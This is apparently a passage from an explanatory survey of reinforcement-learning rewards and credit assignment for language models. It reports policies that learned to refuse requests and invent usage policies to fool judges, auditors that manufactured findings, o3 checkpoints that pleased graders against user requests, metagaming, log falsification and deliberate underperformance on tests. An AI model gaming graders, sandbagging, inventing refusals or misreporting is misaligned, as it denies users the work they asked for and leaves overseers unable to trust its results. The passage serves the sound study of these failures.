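Reflection AI responded to these problems by discarding most of its several million tasks, keeping nearly a million. For command-line tasks, a reference solution had to earn full reward five times out of five, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero every time. The company also built an agent that tried to get the reward without solving the task, and removed every task on which it succeeded. For science questions, it specified units and precision so a model wouldn't lose its reward for answering 3.51 m/s when the key gave 3.5. It graded software fixes in a separate environment, where the model couldn't tamper with the tests.

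### Rubrics and model judges

Medical questions and business reports often have no answer key, but experts can list what a good answer should contain. A **rubric** is a list of such criteria with weights. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and an answer meets the first and last criteria, its reward is 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which a mix of verifiable and rubric rewards did better than either alone.

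*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A constant bias does no harm because it raises every score equally. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that such a bias can't make true quality fall while the judge's score rises. Bias becomes a problem when the policy can increase it, for example by writing longer answers or praising its own work.

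Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three leading models then checked the results. The team looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as met and measured how often the whole panel disagreed:

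| Judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The judges often gave full credit when an answer met only half a criterion or when it mentioned the right topic without making the required point. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one-seventh as many.

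A better judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubric. On medical questions, with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, while less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. They didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, so it remains a plausible guess.

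Judges that reason before scoring are harder to exploit, but policies can still learn to fool them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. With non-reasoning judges in training, the policies' gold scores rose and then fell, as in the earlier study. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores because they had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and add a note saying that the refusal was appropriate. This strategy let an 8-billion-weight model win about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a popular benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. A gold judge can therefore miss over-optimization if it shares a weakness with the judge used in training.

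### Training a model to audit other models

At Anthropic, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to question other models and uncover unwanted behavior. Their paper, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, compares several judge-based rewards on this task.

They first tried two rewards that scored one investigation at a time. One measured how concerning the auditor's findings were when it questioned ordinary production models, and the auditor learned to produce alarming findings by pressuring its targets into confessions. The other was a yes-or-no reward on models with a hidden behavior planted in their instructions, and this auditor became aggressive and manipulative. Across the two experiments, auditors either manufactured problems or stated conclusions they hadn't established.

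Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This worked better, perhaps because an unsupported claim is easier to spot next to a careful investigation. Reflection AI also got better results from comparisons in its chat training, where scoring answers separately had kept the scores in each group within about a quarter of the reward range. But comparing answers doesn't guarantee a reliable reward. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model with a judge that compared pairs, and it still outscored several leading models, probably without writing better answers.

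The auditor's training also needed harmless cases. If every training target has a planted behavior, reporting a problem is always correct. The remedy was to add counterexamples, as with the accidental cues that image classifiers learn. In the best version, half of the targets in each training batch had no planted behavior.

After three passes through the training data, this version compared well with Opus 4.6, a much larger Anthropic model:

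| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism of the investigation | 14.0 (4.6 before training) | 13.1 |

The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. Realism improved even though it wasn't a separate part of the reward. The trained auditor mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario and comparing the target's responses instead of pushing for a confession. Its skill also carried over to harder targets, whose hidden behavior came from additional training rather than written instructions.

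## Dividing one final score among thousands of tokens

A checker or reward model usually scores a language model's answer as a whole. Zhang reports that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, averages about 23,000 tokens per problem on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Agents routinely use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens in one attempt. The training program often gets only a pass or a fail, which is at most one bit of information, and must use it to determine how to change the probability of every token the model wrote.

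### How GRPO turns one score into credit

The usual method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It has five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. The group had 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).
2. A checker or reward model scores each answer.
3. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group: credit = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.
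4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's credit.
5. The program updates the weights with PPO's clipped rule, plus a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the key-and-door task and one succeeds. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each action's credit is its attempt's score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This gives 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 to every action in the successful attempt, including the pointless turn, and −0.25/0.433 = −0.58 to every action in the failed attempts, even if one of those actions was taking the key.

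These are the REINFORCE credits of 3/4 and −1/4, divided by 0.433. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives GRPO as REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline, and notes that the critical reasoning step and the filler tokens get identical credit. Strictly speaking, a baseline shouldn't depend on the action taken, but the group average includes the attempt's own score. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the average update, to 3/4 of its size for a group of four, and doesn't change its direction.

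Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare results count for more. If one answer in a group of 16 is right, it gets +3.87 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. If 15 are right, the one wrong answer gets −3.87. Some versions leave this division out, including the one in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With the coin-flip policy, this happens in (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, of groups of four, but only 1% of groups of 16. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that the credit also falls to zero when every attempt succeeds. To avoid wasting attempts, Reflection AI removed tasks on which its model, Beam, always or nearly always failed or succeeded.

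The original formula averages over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the influence of a token in a 1,000-token answer. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token than short ones. The clipping limit, ε, is often 0.2, but *DeepSeek-R1* used 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage, so a token's probability could rise to eleven times its previous value before the limit applied. According to the paper, a low limit cuts off the gradient for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

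### Why the same credit for every token works

GRPO does not identify which steps were important, yet it can produce large improvements. R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format.

The amount of data partly explains this. R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, with 512 in each of 10,400 training steps. Filler tokens appear in both right and wrong answers, so their credit mostly averages out. A reasoning step that makes success more likely appears more often in right answers, so its credit is positive on average.

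Even when every token gets equal credit, the update moves a token's score less if the token was already likely. The score of a token with a probability of 99% moves a fiftieth as much as that of a token at 50%. By the end of Beam's training, the tokens in its final answers had a typical probability of about 94%, compared with about 50% for the tokens in its reasoning. Most of the change therefore goes to places where the model could easily have written something else.

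The starting model matters as well. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after GRPO training by sampling many answers to each question. Training made the most common answer right more often, but it didn't raise the chance that at least one of the answers was right. Training apparently made correct answers more common among those the model could already give. Knowing which whole answers were right may be enough for that.

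The standard alternative, PPO's critic, has to predict from an unfinished answer whether the final result will be right. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. The critic is also usually about as large as the model being trained, which adds a lot of memory and computation.

In a test on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ, which sets how much PPO relies on the critic, had its usual value of 0.95. With λ = 1, PPO came close to GRPO. The formula for generalized advantage estimation explains why. When λ is 0.95, the prediction error at the end of an answer keeps only 0.6% of its weight 100 tokens earlier, so the credit for early tokens depends almost entirely on the critic. When λ is 1, the final score counts in full toward every token's credit, and the critic only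 provides a baseline.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2024) measured how inaccurate such critics are. It estimated the true value at each step of a solution by having the model finish the solution from there 256 times. It then sampled five possible next steps and checked whether PPO's critic gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, the critic picked the best step only slightly more often than chance would. It still looked well trained by the usual measure, because it explained 70–90% of the variation in results. It had probably learned to tell easy problems from hard ones, which isn't enough to tell a good step from a bad one.

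### Scoring the steps with a process reward model

A **process reward model** scores each step of an answer instead of only the result. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two approaches on grade-school mathematics in 2022. Models rewarded only for final answers got about as many problems right as models rewarded for each step, but they more often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgments of individual steps. A reward model trained on these judgments was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final results.

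Human labels on this scale are expensive, so developers looked for a way to produce them automatically. They have the model finish the solution several times from the end of each step and use the share of correct finishes as that step's label. In the key-and-door task, half of the coin-flip continuations succeed once the agent has the key, so taking the key gets a label of 1/2. The label estimates the value of the situation after the step, not whether the step was correct, so a wrong step that the model usually corrects later can get a high label.

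How the training program uses the scores is just as important. Suppose the reward model gives a partial solution an 80% chance of success. If every step earns its score, five more steps that only restate the problem leave the chance at 80% but add 5 × 0.8 = 4 to the total reward. They would add nothing if each step earned only the change in the score. Potential-based hints in hand-written rewards use the same principle.

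The step-scoring version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* doesn't have this protection. It compares each step's score with the average of all steps in the group, and a token's credit is the sum of these differences for the steps that follow. A model can therefore raise the credit of its early tokens by adding safe steps that score above average. Even so, this version did better than the version with one score per answer when *DeepSeekMath* tested both on two benchmarks with a model of 1.3 billion weights.

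Despite results like this, DeepSeek did not use process reward models for R1. Its developers avoided learned reward models of both kinds for reasoning tasks because they had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training and expensive to retrain. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, lists two further reasons from an account of R1's early failures. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right.

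### Restarting from the middle of an answer

Developers can also measure the value of each step during training without a learned critic or reward model. VinePPO feeds an unfinished answer back to the model, samples nine continuations and takes their average result as the value. Every token in a step gets the same credit, which is the value after the step minus the value before it.

If three of nine continuations sampled from before a step succeed, and six of nine sampled from after it succeed, the step gets a credit of 1/3. With so few samples, the typical error is about 0.22, but the errors are unbiased and average out over training. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success. In one example, a single step contained the key insight, and after it the model always finished the solution correctly.

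They trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, and VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several simpler methods on both. Each round of training took up to five times as long as PPO's with the small model and up to twice as long with the large one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy sooner on the same hardware:

| Model | Updates needed | Total time needed |
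| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 billion weights | 9 times fewer | 3 times less |
| 7 billion weights | 2.8 times fewer | 1.5 times less |

Using nine continuations instead of one or three improved accuracy and made training faster overall. VinePPO also saves memory because it doesn't need PPO's critic, which took an extra 112 GB for the larger model. At the same accuracy on the training problems, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO on new ones, which is useful because difficult problems with checkable answers are scarce.

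The method takes much more computation for long answers. A continuation is on average about half as long as the full answer, so generating nine from each of 10 steps produces about as much text as 45 full answers. With 100 steps, the figure is about 450. Software that generates text in bulk kept the measured slowdown far below these ratios.

### A value model that sees other attempts

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) returns to a learned critic and gives it more information. An ordinary critic receives only the problem and the unfinished answer, so to predict the result it has to infer both the right answer and how the model is likely to continue. This critic also receives up to 31 other attempts at the same problem, each with its score. The attempts provide evidence of the right answer and of how the model tends to go wrong,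 and their average score estimates the value at the start.

The critic is only needed during training, so the finished model doesn't depend on this extra information. Manvi and colleagues trained it on stored attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with 32 attempts at each mathematics problem. To test it, they compared its predictions at nine points in each of 16 attempts with the results of eight new continuations from each point. Seeing other attempts reduced the critic's error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of an answer, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle, and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third.

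Any extra information given to the critic must not include the attempt it is evaluating. If that information revealed that a key-and-door run had succeeded, the critic's best prediction would be 1 before the key, after the key and at the door. The prediction would never change, so no action would get credit. The final reward minus the prediction would also be zero at every step. As with any baseline, the extra information must not depend on the action being evaluated. Other attempts at the same problem meet this condition because the model produces them independently.

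To confirm this, Manvi and colleagues trained three more critics and compared their predictions for individual tokens with those of their own critic:

| Extra information | Training loss | Correlation with the critic that sees other attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.087 | 0.569 |
| The right answer | 0.075 | 0.704 |
| The same attempt and its reward | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The last critic had a perfect training loss and was useless for assigning credit. (The comparison uses their own critic as the standard, so it doesn't show independently how accurate the other two were.)

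They then trained the language model itself on 1,024 new attempts with several methods. These are the percentages of problems it solved afterward:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 9.5 | 72.4 | 45.6 | 80.9 |
| GRPO | 19.0 | 79.6 | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3 | 78.9 | 55.1 | 83.8 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 80.4 |
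| PPO, critic sees other attempts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6 | 79.8 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| PPO, critic sees other attempts, λ = 0 | 29.3 | 84.7 | 70.3 | 86.9 |

With λ = 0, each token's credit is the change in the critic's prediction. This setting ruined training with the ordinary critic but gave by far the best results with the better one. At λ = 0.99 the two critics did about equally well, because the credit then depends mostly on the final result. The earlier failures of PPO on long answers therefore seem to come from inaccurate critics rather than from crediting individual tokens.

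The critic needs a lot of memory because it has to process many long attempts at once. The evidence so far comes from one small model, trained briefly on mathematics with a fixed critic. Over a longer run, the model's behavior would change, and the critic would need updating to stay accurate.

### Credit for each turn of an agent

When a model works as an agent, its attempt divides into turns, each with some reasoning and an action such as a search or a command. GRPO assigns no credit to text returned by tools, since the model didn't choose it, but gives every token the model wrote the same credit. As Zhang points out, a wrong tool call on the third turn then gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

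*ProCredit* (2026) rewards each turn for the progress it makes on the task and calculates credit turn by turn. It also tested a finer version that spreads each turn's reward evenly over its tokens. The finer version's task completion rate was 8.3 percentage points lower with a 4-billion-weight model and 3.6 points lower with a 9-billion-weight model. With the 4-billion-weight model, it did worse even than GRPO. With a 35-billion-weight model, the two versions were about equal.

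The finer version had no new information about which tokens mattered. It assumed that progress builds up evenly during a turn, so a token halfway through the last turn gets half of that turn's reward and the final token gets none. If the model reasons first and then writes the command that carries out the task, the command gets the least credit. Dividing a reward more finely therefore helps only if the data contain evidence of which tokens mattered.

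Other methods get that information by comparing attempts. GiGPO groups turns that start from the same situation and compares what the agent did next. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions* keeps GRPO's credit for the whole attempt and adds more only to a segment that it selects as pivotal and estimates to have a positive effect.

### A teacher's score on every token

If a stronger model already exists, it can provide credit for every token without waiting for a result. In **on-policy distillation**, a student model writes its own answers, and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In the simplest version, the credit is

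log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

In the key-and-door task, suppose the student flips a coin for each choice. The teacher takes the key and opens the door 99% of the time, and turns left or right equally often. We can compare its scores with the credit from GRPO for a group with one success in four:

| Run | GRPO | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key, left, open | +1.73, +1.73, +1.73 | +0.68, 0, +0.68 |
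| Key, left, closed | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.68, 0, −3.91 |

The teacher's scores identify the mistake in the failed run and still give positive credit for taking the key. But they measure how well each action agrees with the teacher, not how much it contributes to success. If the teacher always turned left, whether or not it helped, the student would learn to do the same.

Ordinary distillation trains the student on text the teacher wrote, so the student gets no practice in situations that its own mistakes lead to. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) explains that on-policy distillation reduces this mismatch. However, this method requires the student to generate new attempts throughout training and the teacher to process them all.

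The simple formula is also noisy. When the student can either take the key or leave it, it gets +0.68 half the time and −3.91 the other half, depending on which it picks. A full-vocabulary version compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and calculates the average score directly. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopted this version because scoring only the chosen token often made training unstable. *Motif 3* used only the chosen token. Reflection AI found that, with careful engineering, the full comparison took about as long as the simple formula.

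Developers now use on-policy distillation mainly to combine specialist models into one. DeepSeek trained specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then used more than ten of them as teachers for a single student. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for its previous model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve specialists, while *Motif 3* used seven and Reflection AI used two. During distillation, the students in *Motif 3*, Solar Open 2 and Beam learned only from their teachers' probabilities and got no reward for correct results.

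Beam's student roughly matched its teachers. It scored 40.2% on one set of software tasks and 67.1% on another, compared with 43.4% and 62.2% for the teacher in that area. It isn't clear that other ways of combining models would do worse. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes from merging the specialists' weights directly. But *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that merging weights recovered about as much ability as distillation, although it worked less well for small models and for specialists with overlapping skills. Reflection AI first trained Beam's student on text written by the two experts, and needed on-policy distillation to close the remaining gap.

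This kind of credit still depends on having a good teacher. *Train4Merge* (2026) compared teachers trained with reinforcement learning to teachers trained on examples, all starting from the same model. The reinforcement learning teachers produced better students, possibly because training had changed their weights less and their predictions started closer to the student's.

### Whether finer credit is worth its cost

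Finer credit often improves results for the same number of attempts, but using the extra computation for more attempts might have helped as much. Few experiments test this directly. VinePPO comes closest, because its timings include generating the extra continuations and it still finished sooner than PPO. That comparison used settings tuned for PPO, which should have favored PPO. But the models were small, and their answers were much shorter than those of current reasoning models.

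*Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) compared GRPO with its own method, which assigns credit more finely. With 16 attempts per update, GRPO averaged 57.5% across several benchmarks and the finer method averaged 61.7%. With 64 attempts, GRPO averaged 60.2%. Finer credit assignment therefore improved the average more than quadrupling the number of attempts did, at least in this experiment, which had only one run of each kind.

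In the experiment by Manvi and colleagues, all methods learned from the same number of new attempts, but the critic had also learned from a large stored collection of 32 attempts per problem. Their method makes very good use of such a collection if a developer already has one. The result doesn't show that building the collection and the critic from scratch would beat spending the same computation on GRPO. Training the model to imitate successful attempts helped much less, reaching only 13.0% on AIME 2025 even with the whole stored collection added to the new attempts. The critic therefore extracted something from the collection that simple imitation missed.

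Large training runs that learn from results still mostly rely on coarse credit. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that most methods for language models give every token the same signal, based on the return of the whole attempt. DeepSeek-V4's specialists, six of the seven in *Motif 3*, and Beam's agentic expert all learned through GRPO or a similar method. Beam's developers generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks.

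The time each attempt takes helps explain this choice. Half of Beam's attempts took longer than about 12 minutes, and around 2% took more than an hour. Sampling nine continuations from every turn of a 64-turn attempt would add the equivalent of about 288 full attempts, and the program would also have to restore the files and tools to their state at each turn. GRPO doesn't require this extra sampling or restoring, and it has no critic whose estimates can become outdated as the model changes.

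The case for finer credit is strongest when new attempts are scarce or take a lot of compute, and the steps that mattered can be identified accurately with little compute. A teacher model can do this, since it only has to read the student's text once. For learning from results alone, none of these experiments tested a finer method at the scale of the largest runs.

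## Which behaviours a reward strengthens in practice

Even perfect credit for every token wouldn't determine why a system acts as it does. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door task has learned to pick up the key. It might do this because keys open doors, or because it picks up anything shiny. If the key is the only shiny object in training, both habits produce the same actions and earn the same reward, so differences in reward can't determine which one the agent learns. An observer could tell which habit the agent had only by testing it with another shiny object, such as a coin.

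### The right reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin. The agents kept running to the right, even when this took them past it.

The reward was correct, unlike in the boat race, where the game's score was a poor measure of racing. But "run right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, and running right is probably easier to learn. Researchers call this failure **goal misgeneralization**. It resembles the shortcuts that image classifiers learn, except that the agent stays skillful and still jumps over the obstacles while pursuing the wrong goal.

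Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) begin *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* with CoinRun, where the accidental cue is a direction, and then turn to a version of the problem that is harder to detect. In a language model, the cue could be the **grader**, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model might learn to work out what the grader will accept and aim for that instead of what its developers intended. They call this **reward-seeking**. Moving the coin exposes an agent that runs right, but a new test may not expose a reward-seeking model, because the model will try to do whatever the new test rewards.

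### Turner's argument and the replies

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained on reward does not necessarily learn to seek reward. In REINFORCE, for example, reward only multiplies the update after the episode is over, and the network never has to receive it as an input. The reward strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and that computation may have nothing to do with reward.

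*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes Turner's example of a system that has learned a pattern like "if there is trash near the center of view, grab it". Rewards for collecting trash would strengthen this pattern, but the pattern refers only to trash, not to reward. We therefore can't infer a trained system's goals from its reward function. The CoinRun agents are evidence for Turner's point, since they learned to run right although nobody rewarded them for running right as such.

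*Physics of RL*, an essay that models when reward-seeking should appear, accepts that it need not appear, however long training lasts. In the extreme case, a system could memorize a table with a good action for every training situation. But the essay also notes that researchers have seen models reason about reward without being trained to. Turner's argument shows that a system can do well without thinking about reward, but not how often training produces systems that think about it.

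Højmark and colleagues found examples of reasoning about graders in checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. In another, the model added unrelated text-processing code to its program because the file grader.py checked for it. The transcripts were hand-picked, so they show that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

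A commenter on *Physics of RL* objected that the debate conflates two questions: whether a system plans ahead, and whether it treats the reward process as part of the world it can change. Suppose a health assistant's reward depends on the user's heart rate, sleep and step count. A system that plans ahead but takes the formula as fixed might force the user to exercise forever. One that sees the formula as changeable might tamper with its reward signal. Both outcomes are terrible, but only the tampering is about reward itself. The reply was that the essay drew a different distinction, between taking actions that happen to earn reward and thinking about the grading process, and that a reward-seeking model might behave perfectly well.

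Turner's side of the argument seems right for narrow systems. TD-Gammon chose moves by their predicted results, so in one sense it aimed to win, but its input was a backgammon board and it could not represent the program training it. Language models, by contrast, are trained on a lot of text about graders, tests and training. Experiments are needed to find out whether they use that knowledge to get reward.

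### An equation for how behaviors spread

Suppose we sort a system's attempts by whether they show some behavior, and p is the share that do. A simplified training update multiplies the probability of every attempt by e^(ηR), where R is its reward and η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If attempts with the behavior earn R₁ and the others earn R₀, then

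new p / (1 − new p) = p / (1 − p) × e^(η(R₁ − R₀))

The rescaling factor is the same for both groups, so it cancels. The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of the behavior, and taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + η × (R₁ − R₀)

Each update changes a behaviour's log-odds in proportion to the difference between its reward and that of the alternatives. If rewards vary within each group, using the group's average reward gives nearly the same result as long as η is small.

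For example, a behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts has log-odds of −4.6. If its reward is 0.2 higher than that of the alternatives and η is 0.1, its log-odds rise by 0.02 per update under this rule, and it takes 230 updates to reach 50%. A behaviour that starts at 0.01% is 100 times as rare but takes only twice as long, 460 updates.

With ordinary REINFORCE, which learns rare actions more slowly, the rarer behaviour would take about 93 times as long in a simple choice between two actions. Neither version is exact for a language model, because an update on one prompt also changes its behaviour on others.

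The equation explains the CoinRun result. Suppose the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end in a fraction ε of the levels, and an agent that runs right always misses it in those levels. Running right earns an average reward of 1 − ε and going for the coin earns 1, an advantage of ε. In the original training levels, ε was 0, so the reward favoured neither behaviour. With ε = 0.02 and the same step size, an agent that went for the coin 1% of the time would do so 50% of the time after about 2,300 updates. With ε = 0.1, this would take about 460 updates.

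The equation also implies that a behaviour can spread without doing anything useful. Suppose a model writes "okay" in half of its attempts, mostly after it has found the right approach. Attempts with the word succeed 40% of the time and the others 20%, so the word's advantage is 0.2 and the share of attempts containing it rises. This would happen even if the training program gave the word zero credit, because the right approach becomes more common and the word becomes more common with it.

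Applying the equation requires first sorting the attempts by strategy. Rosu and Wang trained auditors, then used a program to summarize the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts and group the summaries into 14 types. They could then see how the mix of strategies changed during training under five set-ups.

### What the starting model contributes

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as selecting "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a system that influence its actions. A pattern's influence is how differently the system would have acted without it, which is counterfactual credit applied inside the network. Betley argues that researchers should describe language models in these terms because they correspond better to what training changes.

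The essay's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Suppose an honest program passes 8 of 10 tests and gets 1 from the reward model, for a total of 9. A program that stores the expected outputs passes all 10 and gets 0.5, for a total of 10.5. How common cheating becomes depends on this advantage of 1.5, the length of training and how often the agent cheated at the start.

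When several patterns earn the same reward, which of them training strengthens depends only on their starting odds and chance, as in Geodesic's toy models. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point about motivations, by which it means high-level features inside the model that influence which words it picks. Reward can only select among the motivations that the model tries out in training, just as it can't credit an untried action.

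This suggests that developers can influence the outcome by changing either what earns reward or which behaviours and motives are common before the reward is applied. Of the two, only the reward can separate useful behaviours from harmful ones during training, but it can't separate motives that lead to the same actions.

### Why varied training may favor reward-seeking

The reward advantage of a behavior usually changes during training, because the alternatives improve too. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study this. It divides attempts into those in which the model reasons about reward and those in which it doesn't, and lets the model get better at both. Three things then matter:

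- **Skill gap:** how much better the model does when it reasons about reward.
- **Learnability:** how fast each way of working improves with practice.
- **Transfer:** how much a lesson from one training environment helps in others.

How often a model ends up reasoning about the grader depends on how quickly it learns to do the task directly. Suppose it reasons about the grader in 1% of attempts and earns 0.2 more reward when it does. It practises doing the task directly in the other 99%, so this gap shrinks by 1% of its size per update. With η = 0.1 in the selection equation, the log-odds of reasoning about the grader rise by 2 in total, and the behaviour levels off at about 7% of attempts. If the gap shrinks by only 0.25% per update, the log-odds rise by 8 and the share reaches about 97%.

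Now suppose there are 41 environments like the first one. Reasoning about what the grader rewards applies in all of them, so assume that a lesson in it from one environment carries over to each of the others at a tenth of its strength. Assume also that direct skills don't carry over at all, since a trick for one game doesn't help in another. The habit of reasoning about the grader is then reinforced five times as strongly in each environment (1 + 40 × 0.1), so its log-odds rise by 10 instead of 2, and its share goes from 7% to over 99%.

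In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the number of environments grew, as long as it gave an average advantage in skill and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it took, and this relationship was roughly linear on a log-log plot. The pattern held when environments varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another.

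Several assumptions could undermine the result. In the model, direct skill and skill at reasoning about reward are entirely separate, although learning to program surely helps with both, and reward-seeking is either present or absent. One commenter pointed out that the model also ignores how hard a skill is to learn. If reasoning about reward only works when combined with direct skill in each environment, developing the direct skill alone might be easier. Another noted that arithmetic also carries over well and isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should favor anything general, including the abilities that developers want.

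The essay proposes testing this by training small language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and measure the transfer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, takes up this program. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports that experiments on several training set-ups confirmed it. The framework predicts that for the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. Intuitively, if a developer spreads 10,000 attempts over 1,000 environments instead of 10, a trick that works in only one environment can be practiced in 10 attempts instead of 1,000, while a general strategy can still be practiced in all 10,000.

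This is a problem because varied data is also the standard remedy for accidental cues. Moving the coin in some levels penalizes running right, but it wouldn't penalize a habit of finding out what the grader rewards, since that habit gets full reward wherever the coin is. Højmark and colleagues make this argument about language models, and the selection equation makes it more precise. If the grader never makes a mistake, reward-seeking and doing the intended task earn the same reward. If it makes mistakes that the model can predict in 2% of attempts, reward-seeking has an advantage of 0.02, the same advantage that going for the coin had when 2% of the coins moved. A better grader therefore weakens the pressure toward reward-seeking but doesn't create pressure against it.

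### Reasoning about graders grew during o3's training

The best-documented case is the part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracked how often the model reasoned about scoring or oversight that wasn't part of its scenario, which OpenAI calls metagaming. Metagaming increased during this training on tests of both alignment and capabilities. On the alignment tests, which OpenAI hadn't trained it on, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 2% of cases early on and 20.6% later.

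Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. Incentives did matter in a question-answering test. In one version, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and in another, that a low score would. Its awareness of being evaluated rose over training only in the first version, where it had a reason to score badly on purpose.

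The model also increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever or whatever was judging it. OpenAI found these words only by reading many transcripts, and a search for "reward" would have missed them.

Successful cheating stayed very rare in the training environments during this period, so rewarded cheats are unlikely to be the main cause of the growth in metagaming. More likely, thinking about what a hidden test might check also helps a model write a correct program, and the reward for correct programs strengthened the habit. OpenAI suggests that metagaming may be broadly useful for getting high reward.

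OpenAI then compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had also gone through alignment training:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Scoring badly on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

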